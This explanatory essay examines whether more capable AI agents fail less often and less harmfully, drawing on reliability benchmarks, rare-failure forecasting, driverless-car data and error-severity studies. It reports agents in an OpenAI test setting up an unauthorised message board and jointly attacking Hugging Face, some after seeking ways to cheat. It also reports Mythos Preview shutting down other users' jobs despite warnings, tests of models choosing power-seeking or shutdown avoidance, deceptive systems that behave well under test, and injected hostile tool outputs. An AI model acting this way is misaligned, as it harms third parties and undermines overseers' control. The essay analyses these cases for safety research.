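The most thorough comparison across generations is by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did the 26 checked airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files. Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers measured four dimensions:

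- **Consistency** is the average of three scores: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.
- **Robustness** is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changes were five rewordings of each instruction, tool failures with a probability of 20%, and different data formats, such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00".
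- **Predictability** depends on how confident the agent says it is after each task. If its confidence is c, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)².
- **Safety** is 1 minus the risk from broken rules, with risk again meaning probability times severity. GPT-4o read the records of the runs and judged whether the agents had broken rules, such as checking a customer's identity.

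Overall reliability is the average of the first three. The next table shows the average scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* for the five least and five most accurate agents. Calibration is how well an agent's confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates its successes from failures, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
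|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 85% | 97% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid progress in capability. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. The gains look small partly because a score that starts at 0.73 can't rise very far. Between the two groups in the table, the failure rate fell by about two-thirds and the gap between overall reliability and a perfect score fell by a little under half, so reliability lagged behind capability, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

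The amount of improvement also varies widely between dimensions. Rule-breaking fell by almost four-fifths, more than the failure rate did. Calibration improved greatly, but discrimination improved much less, and on GAIA discrimination got worse in some of the newest models. An agent may therefore correctly estimate that it fails about a quarter of the time but be unable to identify which tasks it failed. This is a problem for the hope that a larger system will detect its own faulty conclusions, which requires discrimination.

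Most agents handled tool failures well but remained sensitive to rewording, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

Consistency improved least. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The measure itself may explain part of the pattern, because an agent that nearly always fails is very consistent. The least accurate agent, with 17% accuracy, scored 0.80 for repeating its outcomes, while one with 50% accuracy scored 0.55. A model that improves from 17% to 50% can therefore look less reliable because it now solves some tasks some of the time.

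Comparing agents with equal accuracy avoids this problem. Another agent that was also 50% accurate scored 0.67 for repeating its outcomes, compared with 0.55 for the first. This difference helps Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability is redundant because a capable enough model will also be reliable. They accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but current models are far from always right.

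The final version of the paper, from 2026, corrected a mistake in the score for repeated outcomes. The old formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five scored the same as an even split. Four out of five now scores 0.36. The researchers found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file on the test computer and from websites, and they blocked access to both. They also added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

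These results come from two tests, with one agent program per test, so other tasks could show a different trend. For example, METR's 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at about the same rate, which suggests that reliability is improving about as fast as capability. But an 80% horizon measures success across many tasks, and an agent could reach it while failing the same fifth of them every time.

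### Whether more capable agents break fewer rules

The best evidence here for the capacity argument is the fall in rule-breaking. On the airline tasks, the most capable model from each company had the best record. Every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, usually because it miscalculated or misread the policy. One would expect a more capable model to make fewer such mistakes. The result supports the claim that capacity reduces incompetent breakdowns, but it provides little evidence about agents with a wrong goal.

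*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models from around the end of 2025 on 580 scenarios involving tasks such as managing email, calendars and financial accounts. In 182 of them, the researchers altered what the agent's tools returned, for example by adding hostile instructions or removing some of the data. An agent passed only if it gave a correct answer and used the right tools in the right order. The best combination of model and agent program scored 74.8 out of 100.

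This definition of safety is close to ordinary competence, so more capable models should generally do better on the test. The kinds of failure are more informative. In the stronger models, 52–57% of failures came from skipping a required step, such as creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts. Weaker models more often chose the wrong tool or kept repeating a failed call. A skipped check may be harder for a user to spot, since the event appears in the calendar either way.

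Naik and colleagues also added a program that checked each tool call before the agent made it. It corrected about 20% of the failures and interfered with only 0.5% of the correct runs. All six models scored 2.8 to 7.7 points higher with it than with added safety instructions, so even the stronger models still benefited from an outside check.

### Separating size from training

A new generation of models usually differs from the last in number of parameters, training data, post-training and how long the models reason before answering. The software around the model may change too. If the new generation is more reliable, any of these could be the cause.

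Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read through 900 runs by three models on tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, did better on the benchmark as a whole than Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion, but only marginally better on some of the tasks. The small gap on those tasks is weak evidence about the effect of size, because Maverick uses only 17 billion of its parameters at a time, about half the 32 billion that Roig says Granite uses.

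Roig's other comparison is more useful. DeepSeek V3.1 was the best of the three models and scored higher than DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture and size, so size can't explain the difference. Roig credits it mainly to further training with rewards, but the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

When something the task mentioned was missing, models in these runs often substituted a plausible alternative and carried on. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar fault in older chatbots. Training that rewards helpful answers could encourage this in models of any size.

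To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models from one family that had the same data and training but differ in parameter count. Comparing Qwen3 models on error-incoherence came closer to this than comparing generations does. To isolate the effect of training, researchers need two versions of the same model. To isolate the effect of computation while answering, they can turn reasoning on and off in one model. Companies rarely publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of size in the systems that matter most.

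Zhou and colleagues could examine the effects of training computation and further training separately, because six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models came in raw and further-trained versions. Raw models trained with more computation gave more correct answers but also considerably more wrong ones, because they avoided fewer questions. Further training also reduced avoidance and increased wrong answers. For the smallest BLOOM model, it added only about 1% to the amount of training text. The comparison among raw models doesn't always separate the effect of parameters from that of data, since the largest of the first LLaMA models was trained on 40% more text than the smallest.

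Improvements to the system around the model can have a larger effect than either of these. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents and found substantial progress on short web tasks and narrow coding tasks. But agents that were good at parts of a task were often unreliable at the whole task. In a test of travel planning, GPT-4 often met individual requirements, such as the budget, but met all of them in only 0.6% of its plans. Models with stronger reasoning raised this to about 10%, and adding separate programs to check and criticise the plans raised it to about 65%. Someone who compared only the first and last figures could easily credit the model with the whole gain, although most of it came from the checking.

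## How rare failures are estimated, and how use multiplies them

The fifth premise of the capacity argument is that fewer breakdowns per task mean less total harm. If the average harm per breakdown stays the same, this is true only when the failure rate falls faster than use grows. Checking this requires knowing the failure rate, but the failures that matter most are usually too rare for ordinary tests to measure.

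### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose a company runs its grocery agent through n independent test tasks and sees no catastrophic failure. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − q)^n. With 95% confidence, the company can rule out any rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out is the one for which

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

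Taking logarithms gives q ≈ −ln 0.05 / n, or about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean runs, the agent could therefore still fail about once in a thousand tasks. An agent with that failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean runs. If the company sees a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

It is also hard to tell two models apart from clean test records. If an older model fails once in 10,000 tasks and a newer one fails once in 100,000, the older one has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure and the newer one has a 97% chance. Both will most likely pass, even though their failure rates differ tenfold. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when the true rate is far below 1/n, where n is the number of tests, the observed rate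 is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the result of one run doesn't predict the result of another. A company that runs 300 tasks ten times each has done 3,000 runs, but if the agent fails the same tasks every time, the company has evidence from only 300 cases.

### More use, more failures

If a system has the same failure rate q in each of n independent conversations, the expected number of failures is nq, and the chance of at least one is

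1 − (1 − q)^n

The rates below are invented.

| | Failure rate per conversation | Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| Newer model, same use | 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| Newer model, 100 times the use | 1 in 10 million | 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The newer model fails one-tenth as often per conversation, but people use it a hundred times as much, so the expected number of failures rises from one to ten. Keeping the number at one would require the failure rate to fall a hundredfold. If failure rates fell with model size to the power −0.25, one of the illustrative exponents used earlier, the newer model would need to be 100 million times as large as the older one. With an exponent of −0.5, it would need to be 10,000 times as large.

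A rise in total failures doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. If the extra conversations replace advice from people who would have made an equally bad mistake once in 100,000 cases, ten failures replace about a thousand. This argument applies only to failures that people also make, and not to those that must never happen, because any use adds to the risk of those.

A developer might want a 99% chance of getting through a billion conversations without such a failure. The failure rate would then have to be below about one in 100 billion. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing would take 300 billion runs without a failure, which is 300 times the number of conversations the developer wanted to protect. So for the rarest failures, developers need a way to estimate the rate without waiting for one to occur.

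### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, developed mostly at Anthropic. Because a model's answers are sampled, a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a particular behaviour. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, while the elicitation probability can be 1 in 50 or 1 in 50 million. Even a test with no failures therefore contains information about how close the model came to failing.

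The forecast has four steps:

1. Take a sample of queries, such as 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each. One way is to collect many answers to each query and count the harmful ones. If only one exact answer counts, the developer can calculate p directly from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
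4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n would reach, for an n much larger than the sample.

If ψ_n is that score, the line is

ln(1/n) = aψ_n + b

where a is negative. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the line is approximately straight.

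A straight line in these units means −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries. In the hypothetical example below, it halves each time the number of queries increases tenfold.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

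A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see nothing wrong. But if the trend in the first two rows continues, a set of 100,000 queries should include one that produces the harmful behaviour about one in every seven times it is run.

The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets one reply, which is the earlier formula with a different rate for each query:

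1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Jones and colleagues found that this last risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, asking for instructions to make them. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because that takes much less computation than sampling whole answers. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the result for the worst query in sets of up to 90,000.

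Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were, and the average error was a factor of about 50, presumably because a few forecasts missed badly. The true values ranged from near certainty to less than one in 10^30, and even a large error between two such tiny probabilities does no practical harm. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

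The researchers also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions, meaning actions its developers don't want. They gave it 100,000 sets of instructions for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives an average error of 0.05 in the predicted probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But a developer would need forecasts for the questions where no instructions in the sample had made the bad option the more likely choice. On those questions the method's advantage was much smaller, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

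A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic because any answer containing a key word for the substance counted as a success. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Such a forecast could be wrong for several reasons. It depends on ten data points, so a different sample of queries can change it considerably. The sample may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues assumed that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would be false if attackers adapted to the model or customers found new uses for it. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand queries to the billions that popular models handle each day spans six orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend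 that far, but this is hard to check.

A more basic problem is that the forecast works only if the worst queries in a small sample are milder versions of the worst ones in a large sample. As with Hibbard's error estimates, a sample of ordinary days can't be used to predict what the grocery agent would do with a recall notice. The forecast also requires specifying a behaviour in advance, but a breakdown in a long task may be of a kind nobody thought to measure.

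### Estimating tail risk without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants estimates that don't depend on finding dangerous inputs. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest a project that would cause large-scale harm. Developers would normally rely on adversarial training to prevent this, but users may try inputs the developers never considered, and a deceptive system may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test.

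The alternative is to examine the network's internal workings and calculate how likely they are to produce a catastrophe. In the centre's simplest example, a program flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. Suppose researchers find a feature inside the network that makes the action extreme in each respect, and each feature is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is

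(1/100)^20 = 10^−40

No amount of sampling could measure a probability that small, but a one-line calculation can estimate it. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the features activate independently. If one unusual kind of request activates all 20 features and turns up once in a million inputs, the true probability is at least 10^−6, which is 10^34 times the estimate.

For a whole network, the centre proposes starting with a description of the possible inputs and working out, layer by layer, how the network's activations (the numbers its units compute) would be distributed. The distribution at the last layer then gives the probability of catastrophe. Any such description has to simplify, and a simplification chosen to fit typical inputs may discard whatever matters in the rare ones. For example, a feature that registers how lethal a plan is could be almost useless for describing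 ordinary engineering projects. The centre also doesn't know how to build a program that recognises catastrophes well enough, and it acknowledged that its methods had not yet done better than searching for failures.

The centre argues that rough estimates could still help catch a deceptive system. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for the real world, though these mistakes might be far too rare for testers to find. Because it causes harm deliberately, its probability of catastrophe should still be much higher than that of a system that could cause harm only by accident, so even an estimate wrong by several orders of magnitude might be enough to tell them apart. This would help with the problem noted earlier, that a model behaving well under test shows neither bias nor variance.

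### Experiments on very small models

Wu and Hilton, both at the Alignment Research Center, tested the two approaches on language models with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when a model produced a particular token, such as an unusual word, in response to random strings of a given type, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, so simply counting failures would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

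One approach was importance sampling, which oversamples inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects for the oversampling. For example, suppose a model fails whenever a certain word appears and never otherwise, and the word appears in one input in a million. If a sampler puts the word in half its inputs, the model fails half the time. These inputs are 500,000 times too common, so each failure is counted as 1/500,000 of a failure, and the average is the correct one in a million. Wu and Hilton's samplers identified input changes likely to produce the token by calculating how each input token affected the output.

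The other approach, closer to the centre's proposal, used no inputs on which the model failed. It split the model's final activations on each input into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and paired every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gave about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate was the fraction of them that would produce the token.

Importance sampling did better, but Wu and Hilton still think the other approach is worth pursuing because a search sometimes can't succeed. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Treating the outputs as random still gives an estimate of how often that output occurs.

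The scoring may also have affected the ranking. Importance sampling sometimes found no failing input and gave an estimate of zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities, which a developer worried about a real failure wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the formula with one that accepts zeros and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

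Parulekar and Liu also tried a third method on the same small models. It treats a one-in-a-million event as a series of six stages, with one sample in ten passing each stage. At each stage, the program keeps the samples closest to failure, copies them and alters the copies slightly. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombining activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer a method with that bias.

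All these experiments look at a single output token at temperature zero. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs and actions in the outside world.

### What the methods can say about model size

These methods could in principle test whether larger models have fewer rare failures, but the experiments described so far did not. Wu and Hilton compared how accurately each method worked on models of different sizes. One sampler did better on the smaller models and the other on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond to combinations of tokens in more complicated ways. Jones and colleagues used several Claude models to check the forecasts, not to rank the models. They did compare a smaller model with a larger one as writers of dangerous queries, but that comparison did not measure how often each model gives dangerous answers.

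A proper comparison would need to show how each model's risk grows with the number of queries. Suppose the smaller model is the one in the table of worst queries, with a worst elicitation probability p of 1 in 3,000 among 1,000 queries. A larger model starts much lower, at 1 in 160,000, but its −ln p falls to a third with each tenfold increase in queries, instead of to a half. The two models' worst probabilities are equal at 10,000 queries. At 100,000, the larger model's worst query elicits the failure about one time in four, and the smaller model's about one time in seven. Someone who compared them only on the first 1,000 queries would wrongly choose the larger model for heavy use.

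### When copies fail together

The formula 1 − (1 − q)^n assumes that each use fails independently of the others. Copies of one model have the same weights and often the same instructions, so a shared fault can affect all of them at once.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the copies fail independently, the company can expect one failure a day and will quickly learn about the problem. If a single cause makes them all fail together, on average one day in 1,000, the expected number of failures is the same. But the company then has a 69% chance of seeing no failures in a year, and when a failure does occur, all 1,000 copies fail that day. A year without failures would look like 365,000 successful trials, but it would count as only 365 for this fault because all the copies share the same outcome each day.

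Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that the agents had set up without permission, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of those agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and were active there as it grew.

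If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. If each agent had joined independently at that rate, about 19 of the 533 would have taken part, but about 480 or more did.

Only part of that difference came from agents persuading each other. The agents that found the board by looking for a way to cheat had usually been given a task that was impossible by mistake, so many of them had the same reason to misbehave. But influence clearly mattered too, since hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined the attack after one agent found a weakness and another confirmed it. The agents weren't all copies of the same model. The counts are approximate, because METR had to rely on AI tools to read most of the records and some agents may have taken part only briefly.

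Whatever the causes, the 533 agents were far from independent trials. Testing agents one at a time could have given a fairly accurate failure rate for isolated agents but missed what happened when they could communicate. The researchers behind the hot mess theory hoped that a powerful model's random failures would be unlikely to serve one aim across many copies. But the agents in July came to share an aim because many had the same problem and all could read the same messages.

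### Counting crashes by driverless cars

Driverless taxis are a useful comparison because they rely on learned systems and do the same job many times, and their operators have to report crashes. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

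| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

At the human rate, these miles would have produced about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death. Waymo's cars had about three.

Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a reduction of 100%, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. By the 3/n rule, the rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving that far without such a crash. In Austin, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which is just enough to show an improvement, because the upper bound is 0.14 per million miles and the human rate is 0.17.

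Waymo made this comparison itself, and some of the adjustments are uncertain. It raised the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It made no such correction for serious injuries, which probably understates the human rate. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more than human drivers in Austin.

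These figures show that a learned system can have a low rate of rare harms, but not whether larger networks were the reason.

### Eight hundred cars in a blackout

A rate per mile treats each mile as a separate trial. That assumption fit poorly in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of the city and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they successfully handled 7,000 of them, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But the cars sometimes requested remote confirmation before proceeding, and so many did so at once that replies were slow and the cars stood waiting in the road.

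Waymo's own data show 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and the company said just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals.

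Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car. Suppose, using invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If each of 800 cars asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and nobody waits long. In a blackout, each car might ask after every ten minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, that would be 80 requests per minute, and the queue would grow until about 600 cars were standing still. The precaution would still work well in any test of a single car, and the stoppages wouldn't appear in the table of crash rates unless they led to a crash.

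A similar event happened on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan. Police attributed it to a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026).

A low crash rate also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. In November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways*. Videos had appeared to show one car entering a construction closure and another trying to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere. Neither a few videos nor 271 million miles compared with a benchmark for ordinary streets can establish how often the cars fail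 on freeways.

Shared software has one advantage over human drivers in that a company can correct a mistake in every car at once, but if the correction is incomplete, every car still has the remaining flaw. After a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated their software. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and that in November the company stopped service in San Francisco because its cars were getting stuck in the rain.

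## Whether rarer failures do more harm

A count of failures gives the same weight to a driverless taxi that stalls as to one that kills somebody. The fifth premise of the capacity argument, that fewer breakdowns per task mean less total harm, therefore also depends on how much harm the remaining breakdowns do. Over any period of use,

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × average severity

Suppose an older grocery agent breaks down once in 10,000 tasks, at an average cost of $1,000. Over a million tasks, its owner can expect 100 breakdowns and a loss of $100,000. A newer agent breaks down a tenth as often, so the owner lets it sign long contracts with suppliers, and the average breakdown now costs $100,000. Over a million tasks, the owner can expect 10 breakdowns and a loss of $1 million. The expected loss is ten times as high because the cost of a breakdown rose a hundredfold while the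 failure rate fell only tenfold.

### When a few events do most of the harm

Average severity is hard to estimate if the distribution of harm has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 breakdowns cost $100 and the other one costs $10 million, so the true average is about $10,100. An owner can't estimate that average accurately from a record of 100 breakdowns. There is a 90% chance that all 100 cost $100, in which case the owner would put the average at $100. If one of them cost $10 million, the estimate would be about $100,000.

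Earthquakes are the standard example. The Gutenberg–Richter law relates the number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude m in a region to the magnitude:

log₁₀ N = a − bm

Here a reflects how active the region is, and the slope b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get stronger. When b is about 1, a typical value, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. But each earthquake also releases about 32 times as much energy as one a step lower, so earthquakes between magnitudes 7 and 8 release about three times as much energy in total as those between 6 and 7. Researchers have applied similar laws to forest fires and snow avalanches, according to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024).

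If AI failures followed such a pattern, a developer could eliminate nearly all the small ones and hardly change the total harm.

### An earthquake law for wrong answers

In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), the independent researcher Jason Wang fitted this law to the errors of 21 open models. Each model answered 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law, biology and finance. Two language models judged each answer on a scale from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong detail in an otherwise correct answer scores 1, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, an answer built around the wrong law scores 3, and an invented court case presented as fact can score 4. Wang averaged the two judges' scores. If they differed by more than a point, a third judge scored the answer and Wang took the median.

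In this setting, a low b means that errors thin out slowly as severity rises. Wang estimated it as

b = 0.434 / (average severity − cutoff + 0.25)

where the average covers only errors at or above the cutoff. The cutoff could differ between models, because a program chose whichever one made the law fit best.

Equally accurate models can have different slopes. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made some error, however trivial, on about 59% of questions, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122. Errors should therefore become about 4.5 times rarer with each point of severity for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. If each point also multiplied the harm by ten, total harm would rise with severity for DeepSeek and fall for Ministral. Nobody has measured how much harm a point represents, so the slope alone doesn't give expected harm.

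The error counts don't support the contrast between these two models. In a table based on about 4,000 questions, each model gave 17 answers with errors of severity 3 or more, or about 4,260 per million questions. At 2.5 or more, Ministral made more errors than DeepSeek. The discrepancy probably arises because, in the full results, DeepSeek's slope covers errors of 0.5 or more, while Ministral's covers only those of 2.5 or more. When Wang also fitted Ministral from 0.5, its slope was 0.534, slightly lower than DeepSeek's.

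The same problem affects the result on size. Among 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the correlation between size and slope was −0.56 when the cutoff varied between models, so larger models seemed to have heavier tails. With a cutoff of 1.5 for every model, the correlation was +0.84, so they seemed to have lighter ones. Slopes from different cutoffs describe different parts of the models' distributions, so they can't establish Wang's conclusion that the severe end gets relatively heavier with size while the rest gets lighter.

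The frequency of severe errors is more useful for the capacity argument than the slope. These are the figures for Google's Gemma 3 family.

| Parameters | Any error | Severity 2 or more | Severity 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 39% | 31% | 6.3% |
| 12 billion | 63% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 27 billion | 63% | 8% | 0.6% |

Severe errors became much rarer with size, which favours the capacity argument. But the first row is suspicious because the smallest model seems to make the fewest errors. The second judge often failed to return a score for small models' answers. Only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's 4,000 answers have two scores. If one judge gives an answer 0 and the other gives it 1, the average of 0.5 counts as an error, while a lone judge's 0 does not. A lone judge's 3 also stays a 3, while a second score might have lowered it. Missing scores could therefore make a small model look both more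 accurate and more prone to severe errors. The drop between the two larger models is less likely to have this cause, but it is small, from about 34 answers to 23, and could be chance.

The scoring has other weaknesses too. The two judges' combined score had a reliability of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. An expert checked 340 answers that the judges had scored 2 and thought a third of them deserved 0 or 0.5. Merging the nine levels of severity into seven or five largely changed the order of the models. Three human raters agreed much better (0.85), and Wang reports that their scores strengthen the correlation with size to −0.86. But they rated only about 35 answers per model, far too few to measure a tail, and Wang writes in an appendix to the same paper that it is not yet feasible to check the size result using human scores alone.

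Wang calls any error rated 3 or higher catastrophic, but a wrong citation is catastrophic only if somebody relies on it for something important. The scale also stops at 4, so it can't distinguish an invented ruling that embarrasses a student from one that sends a person to prison. Wang makes a good case for reporting severity alongside accuracy, but doesn't show that larger models' errors do more harm.

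### The mountain guide

Anthropic has made a different argument, based on what people let a model do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws attention to an admission in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. Anthropic considered it both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. (A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developers intend.)

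The card explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. Careful, experienced guides can put clients in more danger than careless novices, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and go with them to more dangerous places. Anthropic writes that such increases in scope and capability "can more than cancel out an increase in caution". In the formula, the failure rate falls, but exposure and severity may rise by more.

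According to the card, Mythos Preview rarely took reckless or destructive actions, but when it did, the consequences tended to be more dramatic than with less capable models. In one case, a researcher asked it to end one evaluation job on a shared server. Despite specific warnings to be careful, it took down all the similar jobs other people were running. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic changed the training in response.

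Anthropic's staff also used the model more widely than its predecessors, often with more access and less supervision. Some of the extra severity may therefore have come from this access rather than from the model's reasoning. The total harm is the same either way, but harm that comes from access is easier to prevent. The card gives no figures for severity or exposure, so its claim about overall risk is an informed judgement that readers can't check by calculation.

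Tests of behaviour alone would have missed the problem. All the versions of the model that Anthropic had used looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6 in every assessment that isolated the model's inclinations. The automated audits could not easily reproduce long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred.

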